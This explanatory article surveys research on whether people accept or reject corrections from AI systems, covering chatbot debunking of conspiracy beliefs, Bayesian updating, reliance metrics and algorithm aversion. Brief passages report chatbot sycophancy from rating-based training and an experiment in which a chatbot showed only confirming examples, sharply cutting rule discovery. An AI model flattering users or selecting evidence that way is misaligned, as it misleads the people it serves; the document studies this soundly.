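# When people accept or reject correction from AI systems

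## What happens when an AI tells someone they are wrong

A correction is a message telling a person that something they believe or have decided is wrong, with or without reasons. AI systems now send many corrections, in chatbot conversations, medical alerts, fraud warnings and comments on computer code. A person accepts a correction by moving their belief or decision toward it. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists run experiments to learn when people accept corrections and whether they should have, since the AI may be wrong.

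Suppose someone who is 80% sure that NASA faked the Moon landings tells a chatbot that the flag in the photographs stands out as if in a wind. The chatbot answers that the landings happened, that a horizontal rod held up the top of the flag, and that a hoax would have needed thousands of people to keep quiet for half a century. This exchange is invented, but both arguments come from conversations that Costello, Pennycook and Rand recorded with believers in conspiracy theories for *Just the Facts* (2026). How sure should the person be after reading the answer, and how sure will they actually be?

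### Three kinds of correction

In the Moon exchange, the AI argues against a belief that the person may have held for years. It challenges the person's reasons for holding that belief.

Advice on an estimate is simpler. The person makes a judgment, sees the AI's, and may revise. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. A pop-up then labeled the person as more likely over 21 or more likely under, without giving reasons, and participants could change their answer. This sort of task is easier to measure precisely than an argument about the Moon, because few people have pride at stake in guessing a stranger's age and the researchers know the right answer.

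When an AI criticizes a piece of work, people can check the criticism against the work itself. If an AI critic (a model that points out possible errors in work under review) objects that a loop in a program skips the last item in a list, the programmer or reviewer can look at the loop. They may accept this objection and reject the next. A critic that reports faults where none exist will waste their time or lead them to break something that worked.

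An AI that argues with or criticizes someone is usually a language model. Developers train such a program on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. It writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time, computing which is likely to come next given the conversation so far. The conversation includes the person's own message, so a message about a particular claim makes a reply about that claim likely. The training text also covers far more subjects than anyone could study. Costello and colleagues point out that a human debunker, however well informed, knows only a small fraction of the evidence bearing on all the theories people might bring up. A language model can respond to the reasons a particular person gives, whereas a leaflet has to address the typical believer.

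That procedure does not guarantee that the reply is true. Training on ratings also tends to make chatbots less likely to correct people, because people like agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) attributes chatbots' habit of agreeing too readily partly to this training.

### Why people accept and why they resist

Suppose the Moon sceptic's confidence drops. Costello and colleagues sort the possible explanations into three families.

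According to the content account, the person changed their mind because they learned about the rod, which bears directly on their reason for doubting. If this is right, the same facts should be about as persuasive from another speaker, and a chatbot that gives no facts should persuade poorly.

On the source account, the person deferred because of who or what they thought was speaking. They may have relied on the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is objective and accurate because it is a machine. Experiments have found that people sometimes give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation) and sometimes prefer human judgment, especially after seeing an algorithm err (algorithm aversion). Knowing that a correction comes from an AI could therefore make people either more or less likely to accept it.

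The interaction account attributes the effect to the conversation itself. A chatbot is patient, does not appear to judge, and lets a person keep raising objections until they run out or get tired. If this account is right, a single written message should be much less effective than a dialogue. These accounts can all be partly true, though the experiments on conspiracy beliefs suggest that content matters more.

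Resistance to correction has its own vocabulary. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. Counterarguing means thinking up objections while the other side is still talking. Reactance is resistance to a felt threat to one's freedom, and it can make a person hold more firmly to the original choice. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined plans such as watering the garden with a hosepipe, to which a chatbot then objected. Blunt instructions about what they should and should not do produced more reactance, and weaker intentions to follow the advice, than polite suggestions did. The plans came from a script, so the study is better evidence about tone than about beliefs people actually hold.

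Face threat is a threat to a person's social standing. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) summarises politeness theory, which distinguishes positive face, the desire for approval, from negative face, the desire for autonomy. A correction can threaten both by implying that the person was foolish and pressing them to change. Participants reported that this stung more coming from a computer, though one might expect it to sting less.

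Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) states that people usually grow sceptical or disengage once they recognise an attempt.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that some participants moved away from the AI's position. Many of them had misread which side the AI was on, so shifts like this can easily be mistaken for reactance.

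### A Bayesian model of a reported correction

None of these terms settles whether the person is right to resist. Someone who dismisses a correction may be protecting a cherished belief or have good reason to distrust the speaker. Bayes' rule, the standard probability rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows what a person should conclude given what they think of the AI.

In the simplest case, the AI says that a claim is false and gives no reasons. If a person is 80% sure of each of 100 claims, and their confidence is well founded, then 80 of the claims are true and 20 are false. If they think the AI is right 90% of the time, they should expect it to wrongly deny 8 of the true claims and rightly deny 18 of the false ones. Since 8 of those 26 denials concern true claims, a denial should lower the person's confidence in a claim from 80% to about 31%.

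Someone who is 80% sure of a claim should expect 80 of 100 such claims to be true. If they think an AI is right only 60% of the time, they should expect it to deny 32 of the true claims and 12 of the false ones. After a denial, their confidence should therefore fall to 32/44, or 73%. If they think the AI would deny the claim whether or not it was true, the denial carries no information, and they should stay at 80%.

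In general, let *p* be the person's confidence beforehand, *a* the chance that the AI would deny the claim if it were true, and *b* the chance that it would deny the claim if it were false. Then

$$P(\text{claim true, given the denial}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Everything the person thinks about the AI enters through *a* and *b*. Researchers commonly split a speaker's credibility in two: *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* separates expertise, the capability to give accurate information, from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. For an AI, the second amounts to what the person supposes its makers or operators want it to do. Write *r* for how often the AI is right when it reports straight, and *m* for the chance that it would deny the claim regardless. Then

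$$a = m + (1-m)(1-r), \qquad b = m + (1-m)\,r$$

Starting from 80% confidence, this gives:

| What the person thinks of the AI | *a* | *b* | Confidence after the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, no agenda | 0.10 | 0.90 | 31% |
| Right 60% of the time, no agenda | 0.40 | 0.60 | 73% |
| Right 90% of the time, but an even chance it would deny regardless | 0.55 | 0.95 | 70% |
| Always right, but an even chance it would deny regardless | 0.50 | 1.00 | 67% |
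| Certain to deny regardless | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

A person who finds the AI mediocre ends up at 73%, and a person who finds it excellent but suspects an agenda ends up at 70%, so the two look the same from the outside. A designer needs to respond to them quite differently, though, because proof of accuracy barely reduces the effect of suspicion. Even if the AI went from 90% right to perfect, the suspicious person would only move from 70% to 67%.

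The split between competence and motive here simplifies a model of political sources from *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025). In that model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert guesses, and a fully biased source says whatever suits its side. A speaker's bias therefore doesn't weaken a statement that goes against it. If the person thinks the AI tends to agree with users regardless of whether they are right, a denial from it should still move them all the way to 31%, because a tendency to agree cannot explain the denial.

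Young and de‐Wit tested the model on 145 British participants, who read dialogues set in an imaginary country and judged how far one character should believe a report about a government policy. The model accounted for about 95% of the variation in average answers between conditions. Participants did find sources more persuasive when they spoke against their own side. But all the sources were human, and the participants had no stake in the policies. The study is therefore good evidence of how people think one should reason, but weaker evidence of what they do when a chatbot contradicts them.

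A correction also changes what the person thinks of the AI. The person in the earlier example gives even odds that the AI has an agenda and would deny the claim whether or not it was true. An AI with that agenda was certain to deny the claim, while one without it that is right 90% of the time had only a 26% chance of doing so, given how likely the person thought the claim was. After the denial, the person's suspicion of an agenda should rise from 50% to 79%. The surer someone is of a claim, the more credibility the AI loses by denying it, even if that person reasons rationally.

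*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested for this effect with human sources, such as a nurse who recommends valium for a cough. Ratings of the sources' reliability fell by about 1.1 points on a 10-point scale after unexpected claims. In a second sample they fell by only 0.2 points, too uncertain a change to distinguish from zero. There was stronger evidence that people became less confident in a claim when it came from a source they thought unreliable, as though that source were wrong more often than right (*r* below one half in the formula). If someone is 80% confident in a claim and thinks an AI is right only 30% of the time, the AI's denial of the claim would raise their confidence to 90%.

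In a study by Kovach and colleagues, people contradicted by a real AI changed their estimates more than they should have under the formula when they were nearly certain, and less when they were unsure. The AI classified as under 21 about 70% of the people who were under 21 and about 17% of those who were over. By the formula, someone 97.6% sure that a face was over 21 should fall to about 91% when the AI disagrees, but participants who started there fell to 77.6% on average. Someone 55% sure should fall to about 23%, a drop of 32 points, but participants in that range moved only about 8 points. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made little difference.

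(The calculation treats the AI's mistakes as unrelated to the person's own, which is doubtful when both are judging the same photograph. Kovach and colleagues relaxed that assumption, and their Bayesian model still fitted worse than its rivals.)

A cruder rule predicted people's responses better than the Bayesian model. Under this rule, a person finds the nearest belief consistent with the message, here 50%, and moves a fixed fraction of the way there, so someone at 97% moves much further than someone at 55%. The rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the pooled data, against 42% for the Bayesian model. However, when Kovach and colleagues compared the Bayesian model with a more flexible version of the rule, roughly a third of individual participants looked more Bayesian. The Bayesian formula is best read as a standard for what a person should conclude rather than a forecast of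 how far they will move.

### Evidence a person can check

So far the AI has only given a verdict, which is as credible as the AI itself. Reasons can change that. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that tells a user applications close on Friday, citing the agency's official notice. Suppose the user was 80% sure the deadline was Monday. If the assistant only mentions the notice, the user still has to rely on *r* and *m*, because the AI might have misread the notice or made it up. With a link, the user can open the notice and read "Friday" for themselves. Their confidence then depends on how often an agency prints the wrong date. If that happens one time in a hundred, their confidence in Monday should fall to about 4%, whatever they think of the AI.

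Chatbots have not often cited outside support for what they say. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a reply from the user. About 32% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.3% contained a written web address, though the saved records may have lost some links that users saw. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers, sometimes just by asking whether the AI was sure, which meant relying on the same AI they doubted.

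The AI's competence still matters a little when it presents evidence, since a person may need help to see what a fact implies. Its motive matters more, because it chooses which facts to show. Batista and Griffiths demonstrated the effect of that choice with a number puzzle. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and had a chatbot supply further sequences while the participants guessed. The rule was that all three numbers were even. When the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When it was meant to show only sequences that fitted both the true rule and the participant's current guess, 8.4% found it.

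## Measuring whether a correction was accepted and whether it should have been

To compare people with the Bayesian standard, researchers need to measure how much those people changed their minds after a correction. There are several ways to measure this, and they can give quite different results for the same conversation.

### Recording how far people move

Researchers often measure changes in belief by asking for the same rating before and after a correction. Costello and colleagues had participants describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, which a language model restated as a short claim. Participants rated their confidence in the claim before and after talking to the AI, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). In the second of two experiments, average confidence fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9.

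An average like that could come from everyone's belief weakening a little or from a few people abandoning theirs altogether. Counting the people who cross the midpoint helps to tell these apart. Of the 324 participants who began above 50 and discussed their theory with the AI, 75 (23.1%) finished below 50. The count can also mislead, because it includes someone who drops from 51 to 49 but not someone who drops from 95 to 55.

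If a question has a fixed set of answers, researchers can record whether the person switched. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five with an adviser. They recorded both switches to the adviser's answer and changes in confidence, since a person can become less sure without switching. Other researchers count how often the final answer agrees with the AI's, a weaker measure because it includes people who agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that counted switches and eight that counted agreement.

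For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 40, receives advice of 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If the AI's position on a conspiracy theory is treated as 0 on the belief scale, the average participant above gave it a weight of 14.6/80.5, or about 0.18.

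The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. If someone guesses 78, receives advice of 80 and ends at 84, the weight is 3. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops rounds in which the gap was under five units, then raises any negative weights to 0 and lowers any above 1 to 1. A person who goes from 40 to 30 after advice of 80 has a weight of −0.25, which becomes 0, as if they had ignored the advice instead of moving away from it. The paper's other method finds the single weight that best fits all the rounds together. A round with a gap of 20 then counts 16 times as much as a round with a gap of 5, so rounds with small gaps have little effect on the result.

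Chat logs from ordinary use contain no first rating. Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies to chatbots and counted a user as accepting an answer if the user carried on without visibly checking or disputing it. That category must include people who disbelieved the answer but didn't bother to say so.

### Why acceptance is a poor target

All of these measures record movement toward the AI, whether or not the AI was right. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) tested the effect of making advice more agreeable. They gave 462 working adults six questions comparing populations, and the AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen. Some participants saw a neutral recommendation, while others saw the same recommendation in a message that acknowledged their perspective and called their first answer understandable.

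The considerate message multiplied the odds of switching by 1.80 when the AI was right and by 1.51 when it was wrong. The difference between those figures was too uncertain to show that the message's effect depended on whether the AI was right. A company that tracked only acceptance would have counted every extra switch as a success, including switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

### The two rates of appropriate reliance

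Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring right and wrong corrections separately. Their method requires the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. It yields two rates:

- The share of right corrections taken, which they call relative AI reliance. Of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right, it is the fraction in which the person changed to the right answer.
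- The share of wrong corrections refused, which they call relative self-reliance. Of the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong, it is the fraction in which the person kept the right answer.

Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that includes these cases. It classifies people as over-reliant if they gave a wrong answer, heard the same answer from the AI and kept it, even though the AI didn't change their answer.

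Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them, so the person is right on the other 40. If the person accepts 45 of the 60 right corrections (75%) and rejects 28 of the 40 wrong ones (70%), they finish with 73 right answers. Always deferring to the AI would have given them 60, and never deferring would have given them 40.

Now suppose a friendlier tone makes the same person more willing to accept any correction, so that they accept 54 of the right corrections and reject only 19 of the wrong ones. They accept 75 corrections instead of 57, but still finish with 73 right answers. If the AI had been right in only 40 of the disagreements, the same change in acceptance rates would have reduced the expected number of right answers from 72 to 64.5.

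Whether a person's judgment adds anything therefore depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. If *q* is that proportion, *T* the share of right corrections taken and *R* the share of wrong corrections refused, then

$$\text{share of disagreements ending in a right answer} = qT + (1-q)R$$

With *T* at 75% and *R* at 70%, the person does better than always deferring as long as *q* is below about 74%. If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements, the same person would get about 75 out of 100 right, while always deferring would get 90.

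An AI's overall accuracy is a poor estimate of *q*, because it includes the easy cases that both the AI and the person get right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The AI systems were right 77% of the time overall but in only about 62% of disagreements. People accepted only 34% of the corrections that were right and rejected 80% of those that were wrong.

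| Response to 60 right and 40 wrong corrections | Right ones taken | Wrong ones refused | Total accepted | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 60 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Never defers | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Person in the example | 45 | 28 | 57 | 73 |
| Same person, readier to accept | 54 | 19 | 75 | 73 |
| Average rates in Berger and colleagues | 20 | 32 | 28 | 52 |

At the rates that Berger and colleagues found, people would have done better to defer every time. They could improve by accepting more corrections or by getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones, and signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates these. It measures discrimination as

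$$d' = z(\text{share of right corrections taken}) - z(\text{share of wrong corrections taken})$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The person in the example scores 1.20 before the change of tone and 1.22 after it, so they became more willing to accept corrections without getting noticeably better at judging them. The average rates in Berger and colleagues work out at only 0.43.

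Experts can be even more reluctant to accept correction. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologists accepted 10% of the AI's corrections when it was right and rejected 86% when it was wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, they changed 139 wrong answers to right ones and 82 right answers to wrong ones, and their average accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

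Some researchers merge the two rates into one score of appropriate reliance, which can rise simply because people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the merged score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign they had become better at catching errors. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), found a trade-off in using explanations that included examples. People who saw them accepted more right corrections than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case, but refused fewer wrong corrections than people who got no explanation.

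Studies of conspiracy beliefs usually have the AI argue only against false beliefs. This measures how often people accept corrections that are right, but not whether the same people would reject an equally fluent argument against something true.

### What can fake an effect

A drop in belief after a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their confidence in their theory at 50 or above, so some of the drop could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose someone's confidence varies between 40 and 70 from day to day. If they qualify on a high day, their next rating will probably be lower even if the conversation has no effect.

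Regression to the mean would lower confidence even among people who received no correction. Costello and colleagues therefore had some participants talk to an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system, as a control. Their average confidence in their theories fell by 1.4 points, which leaves about 13 of the 14.6 points lost by corrected participants attributable to the correction. Only 1.5% of the control participants who began above the midpoint fell below it. A control conversation also accounts for the effects of answering the same question twice and of spending several minutes with a chatbot.

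Having a control group talk to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats, does not fully rule out the wish to please the experimenter. People who have just heard an AI argue against their theory can more easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. If they only pretend to change their minds, the drop in belief should shrink when researchers ask again later. In the 2024 experiments that Costello and colleagues were following up, the drop was essentially unchanged after two months. That makes pretence less likely, though people may also repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. On questions with a right answer, researchers can pay for accuracy, as Schemmer and colleagues did with 12 cents for each correct decision.

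Unequal dropout can also create an apparent effect. If people annoyed by the AI quit, those who remain will look more persuadable than the group that started. Different dropout rates between groups are the warning sign. Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of participants from the full conversation, 2.4% from the control conversation and 0.8% from a version with a single written message. They reran the analysis as though everyone who left had kept their original belief, and the gap between the full and control conversations was still 12.5 points. Even if all 18 people who left the full conversation had started at the average and become 100% certain of their theory, the average drop in that group would have been about 12.9 points instead of 14.6.

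Confidence ratings can also mislead when the rated statement includes a reason for the belief. Suppose the Moon sceptic rates the statement "NASA faked the landings, as the waving flag shows." After learning about the rod in the flag, they may give the statement a lower rating while remaining just as sure that NASA faked the landings. Costello and colleagues checked for this by leaving participants' evidence out of the statement for one group. That group's confidence fell at least as much as that of participants whose statements included their evidence.

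### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice.

Questionnaires about trust predict reliance only moderately. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested a questionnaire on 146 people who had first disagreed with an AI about how urgently a patient needed care. Trust in the AI's advice had a correlation of 0.35 with following it, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between people. Scores on a questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust had a correlation of only 0.07 with following the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)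 reports a somewhat stronger correlation between trust and reliance of 0.425, or about 18% of the variation.

How much people say they trust an AI can differ from how often they follow it. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues rated an assistant that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed it on 61% of final questions. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI, and for half of them highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Participants accepted 38.9% of the AI's correct corrections with the highlighting and 29.6% without it, though average trust was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

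More trust can also mean worse decisions. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its corrections when they were right, but rejected fewer when they were wrong.

### Reading a finding of no difference

In the hotel experiment, participants refused 71.9% of wrong corrections without highlighting and 69.5% with it. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.54), meaning that chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that highlighting had led people to accept more of the right corrections without simply making them accept more advice in general.

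The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 5. The experiment did not detect harm, but it was too small to rule out harm large enough to matter, since a 10-point loss would be as large as the improvement in accepting right corrections.

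*The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* interprets a similar result more carefully. It reports no significant correlation between people's trust in AI and how much their treatment of answers varied with the stated source, but adds that this does not establish that trust plays no role.

Researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If that threshold were 5 percentage points, the hotel experiment would fail the test. Even if highlighting truly made no difference to refusals, an experiment of the same design would need roughly 1,100 participants for an 80% chance of passing.

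Berger and colleagues applied a Bayesian version of this idea to a different procedure, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles disagreements. They treated accuracies within one percentage point of each other as practically equivalent. The procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people AI advice, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.3, all of it outside that margin.

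Bayes factors compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no difference means the data are five times as probable if there is no difference as they are under a stated alternative. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 83% sure of no difference. The Bayes factor depends on the alternative, and if the alternative predicts huge effects, even a modest real effect can look like evidence for no difference.

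Costello and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 5.3 in favour of no difference between the group whose statements left out their evidence and the ordinary procedure. But the plausible range ran from a drop 1.6 points smaller than under the ordinary procedure to one 6.1 points larger. The experiment's comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 6 or 7 points, more than half the total effect of the ordinary conversation.

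## Deciding where an AI will be listened to, before and after it makes a mistake

How often people accept an AI's corrections, right or wrong, varies with the task and can change after they see the AI make a mistake. In experiments, people who had watched an algorithm err tended to avoid relying on it (algorithm aversion), while people who had not yet seen any results tended to favor its advice (algorithm appreciation). Most of these algorithms were simple statistical models that gave a number without reasons, so the results apply only partly to a chatbot that gives reasons for its corrections.

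### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies for *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made forecasts.

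Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another group watched the model do the same. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten students, so nobody could use the model's forecasts for some and their own for others.

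The model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and participants' missed by 27, so choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not discourage people from relying on their own forecasts.

The other studies varied the design. In one, 206 people saw both sets of results under three payment rules, and the reluctance appeared under all of them. The fewest people chose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles was good enough to earn money, an easier target that raised people's confidence in themselves. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, asked people to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. The model was far better at this, missing by about four ranks while participants missed by more than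 eight. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model and another participant, rather than between the model and themselves. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was not significant in the smaller airline study (*p* = 0.11), but it was in the larger one, where 232 of the 257 people who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better.

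Confidence ratings followed the same pattern. In the larger airline study, average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.75 in the control group and 3.36 among people who had seen both perform. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was nearly the same in the two groups, at 2.92 and 2.90.

Some of that lost confidence was justified. The control group in the airline study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. People who had watched the model expected 16, which was still far too many. Their mistake was to prefer a human forecaster who was even less accurate, and many seem to have known this. People who saw both expected the model to miss by 6.5 ranks and themselves by 8.3. Most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human.

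The effect was also smaller than the name "algorithm aversion" suggests, at least in one group for which Dietvorst and colleagues gave percentages. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it make mistakes still chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

### Weighing advice before any feedback

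Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Some read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and the rest read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. On average, people moved 30% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from other participants, and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would end up at about 154 in the first case and 156 in the second.

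People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm on less mathematical tasks. When 215 people forecast how songs would place on the Billboard chart, they gave advice a weight of 0.21 if it came from people and 0.37 if it came from an algorithm. When 286 people predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date, the weights were 0.26 and 0.38. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

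People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 earlier guesses, while the human advice came from one person picked at random from the same 314. To be accurate, participants should have adopted the algorithm's estimate completely and moved about halfway toward the person's. On average, they moved 34% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate and about a quarter of the way toward the person's, so they underused the algorithm's advice more.

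Expertise made people less receptive to advice. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues also resisted advice, accepting only a tenth of the corrections that an AI got right.

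### Why both findings can hold

The two sets of experiments measured different decisions at different moments.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people had seen of the algorithm | Its forecasts next to the right answers | No results |
| What they decided | Whose forecasts to use from then on | Usually, how far to move toward one piece of advice |
| What the algorithm competed with | Their own forecasts, or another person's | Usually, the same advice credited to other people |

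The results are consistent where the conditions overlap. In the control groups of the 2015 studies, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues then gave the airline task to 403 new people, without any feedback, and asked them to choose a forecaster. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves.

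That drop from 88% to 66% matters for corrections because people being corrected already have an answer of their own. But they can accept one correction without committing to accept the next ten, so they commit to less than participants did in Dietvorst and colleagues' study. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments also had little besides the source label to go on, whereas a debunking dialogue gives people arguments to judge.

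### Which tasks favour an AI

Two reviews from 2025 pooled the experiments to find out where people prefer AI to humans. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0 means people have no preference, and a negative *d* means they prefer humans.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that personal treatment is unnecessary. Where both conditions held, the average difference was 0.27 standard deviations in favour of AI. This means that if one randomly chosen person rates the AI and another rates the human, the AI gets the higher rating about 58% of the time. In all other cases, the average difference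 was 0.50 standard deviations in favour of humans, and the AI gets the higher rating about 36% of the time.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films. AI does well at both tasks, but they seem to call for personal attention. They also resist it for running an experiment with human participants, an impersonal task at which they think AI is worse.

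The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. With eight outliers removed, the averages were:

| AI seen as more capable than people | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Average *d* | Range expected to hold 80% of new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

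The ranges in the last column limit how far a designer can rely on the framework. Even in the favourable case, roughly one new result in five should show a preference for humans. Still, the framework does better than the common idea that people trust machines with logical tasks and humans with emotional ones. When Qin and colleagues sorted the same studies by how analytical or emotional the task was, no combination reliably identified the tasks on which people preferred AI.

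It is harder to decide which row a task belongs in. Coders rated the tasks for capability and personal treatment, but the participants may have seen them differently. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may consider ranking résumés by computer impersonal, while the applicants find it very personal. Correcting a conspiracy belief is just as hard to place, because the facts are impersonal but the belief may matter a great deal to the person who holds it. Designers would have to ask the people they plan to correct how they see the task.

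*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21, a mild preference for humans. The researchers also compared results by label, field, year and research method, and posted the full output online as *Descriptive Statistics*. By label, the average was −0.83 for robots and between −0.17 and −0.24 for algorithms, assistants and other AI systems. By field, it was −0.80 in transport, −0.45 in law and public safety, and −0.12 in operations and management.

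Whether the human alternative was an expert helps to explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation where others found aversion. The average was −0.27 when the alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. People who seem to reject AI may mostly prefer a doctor or lawyer to it, and would have no such preference for a non-expert.

Resistance has also declined. The average was −0.42 in work published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. For judgments of competence and performance, the recent average was 0.02, while feelings about AI and behavior toward it remained somewhat negative. The newest articles date from 2023, so the review provides little evidence about people who have since grown used to talking to chatbots.

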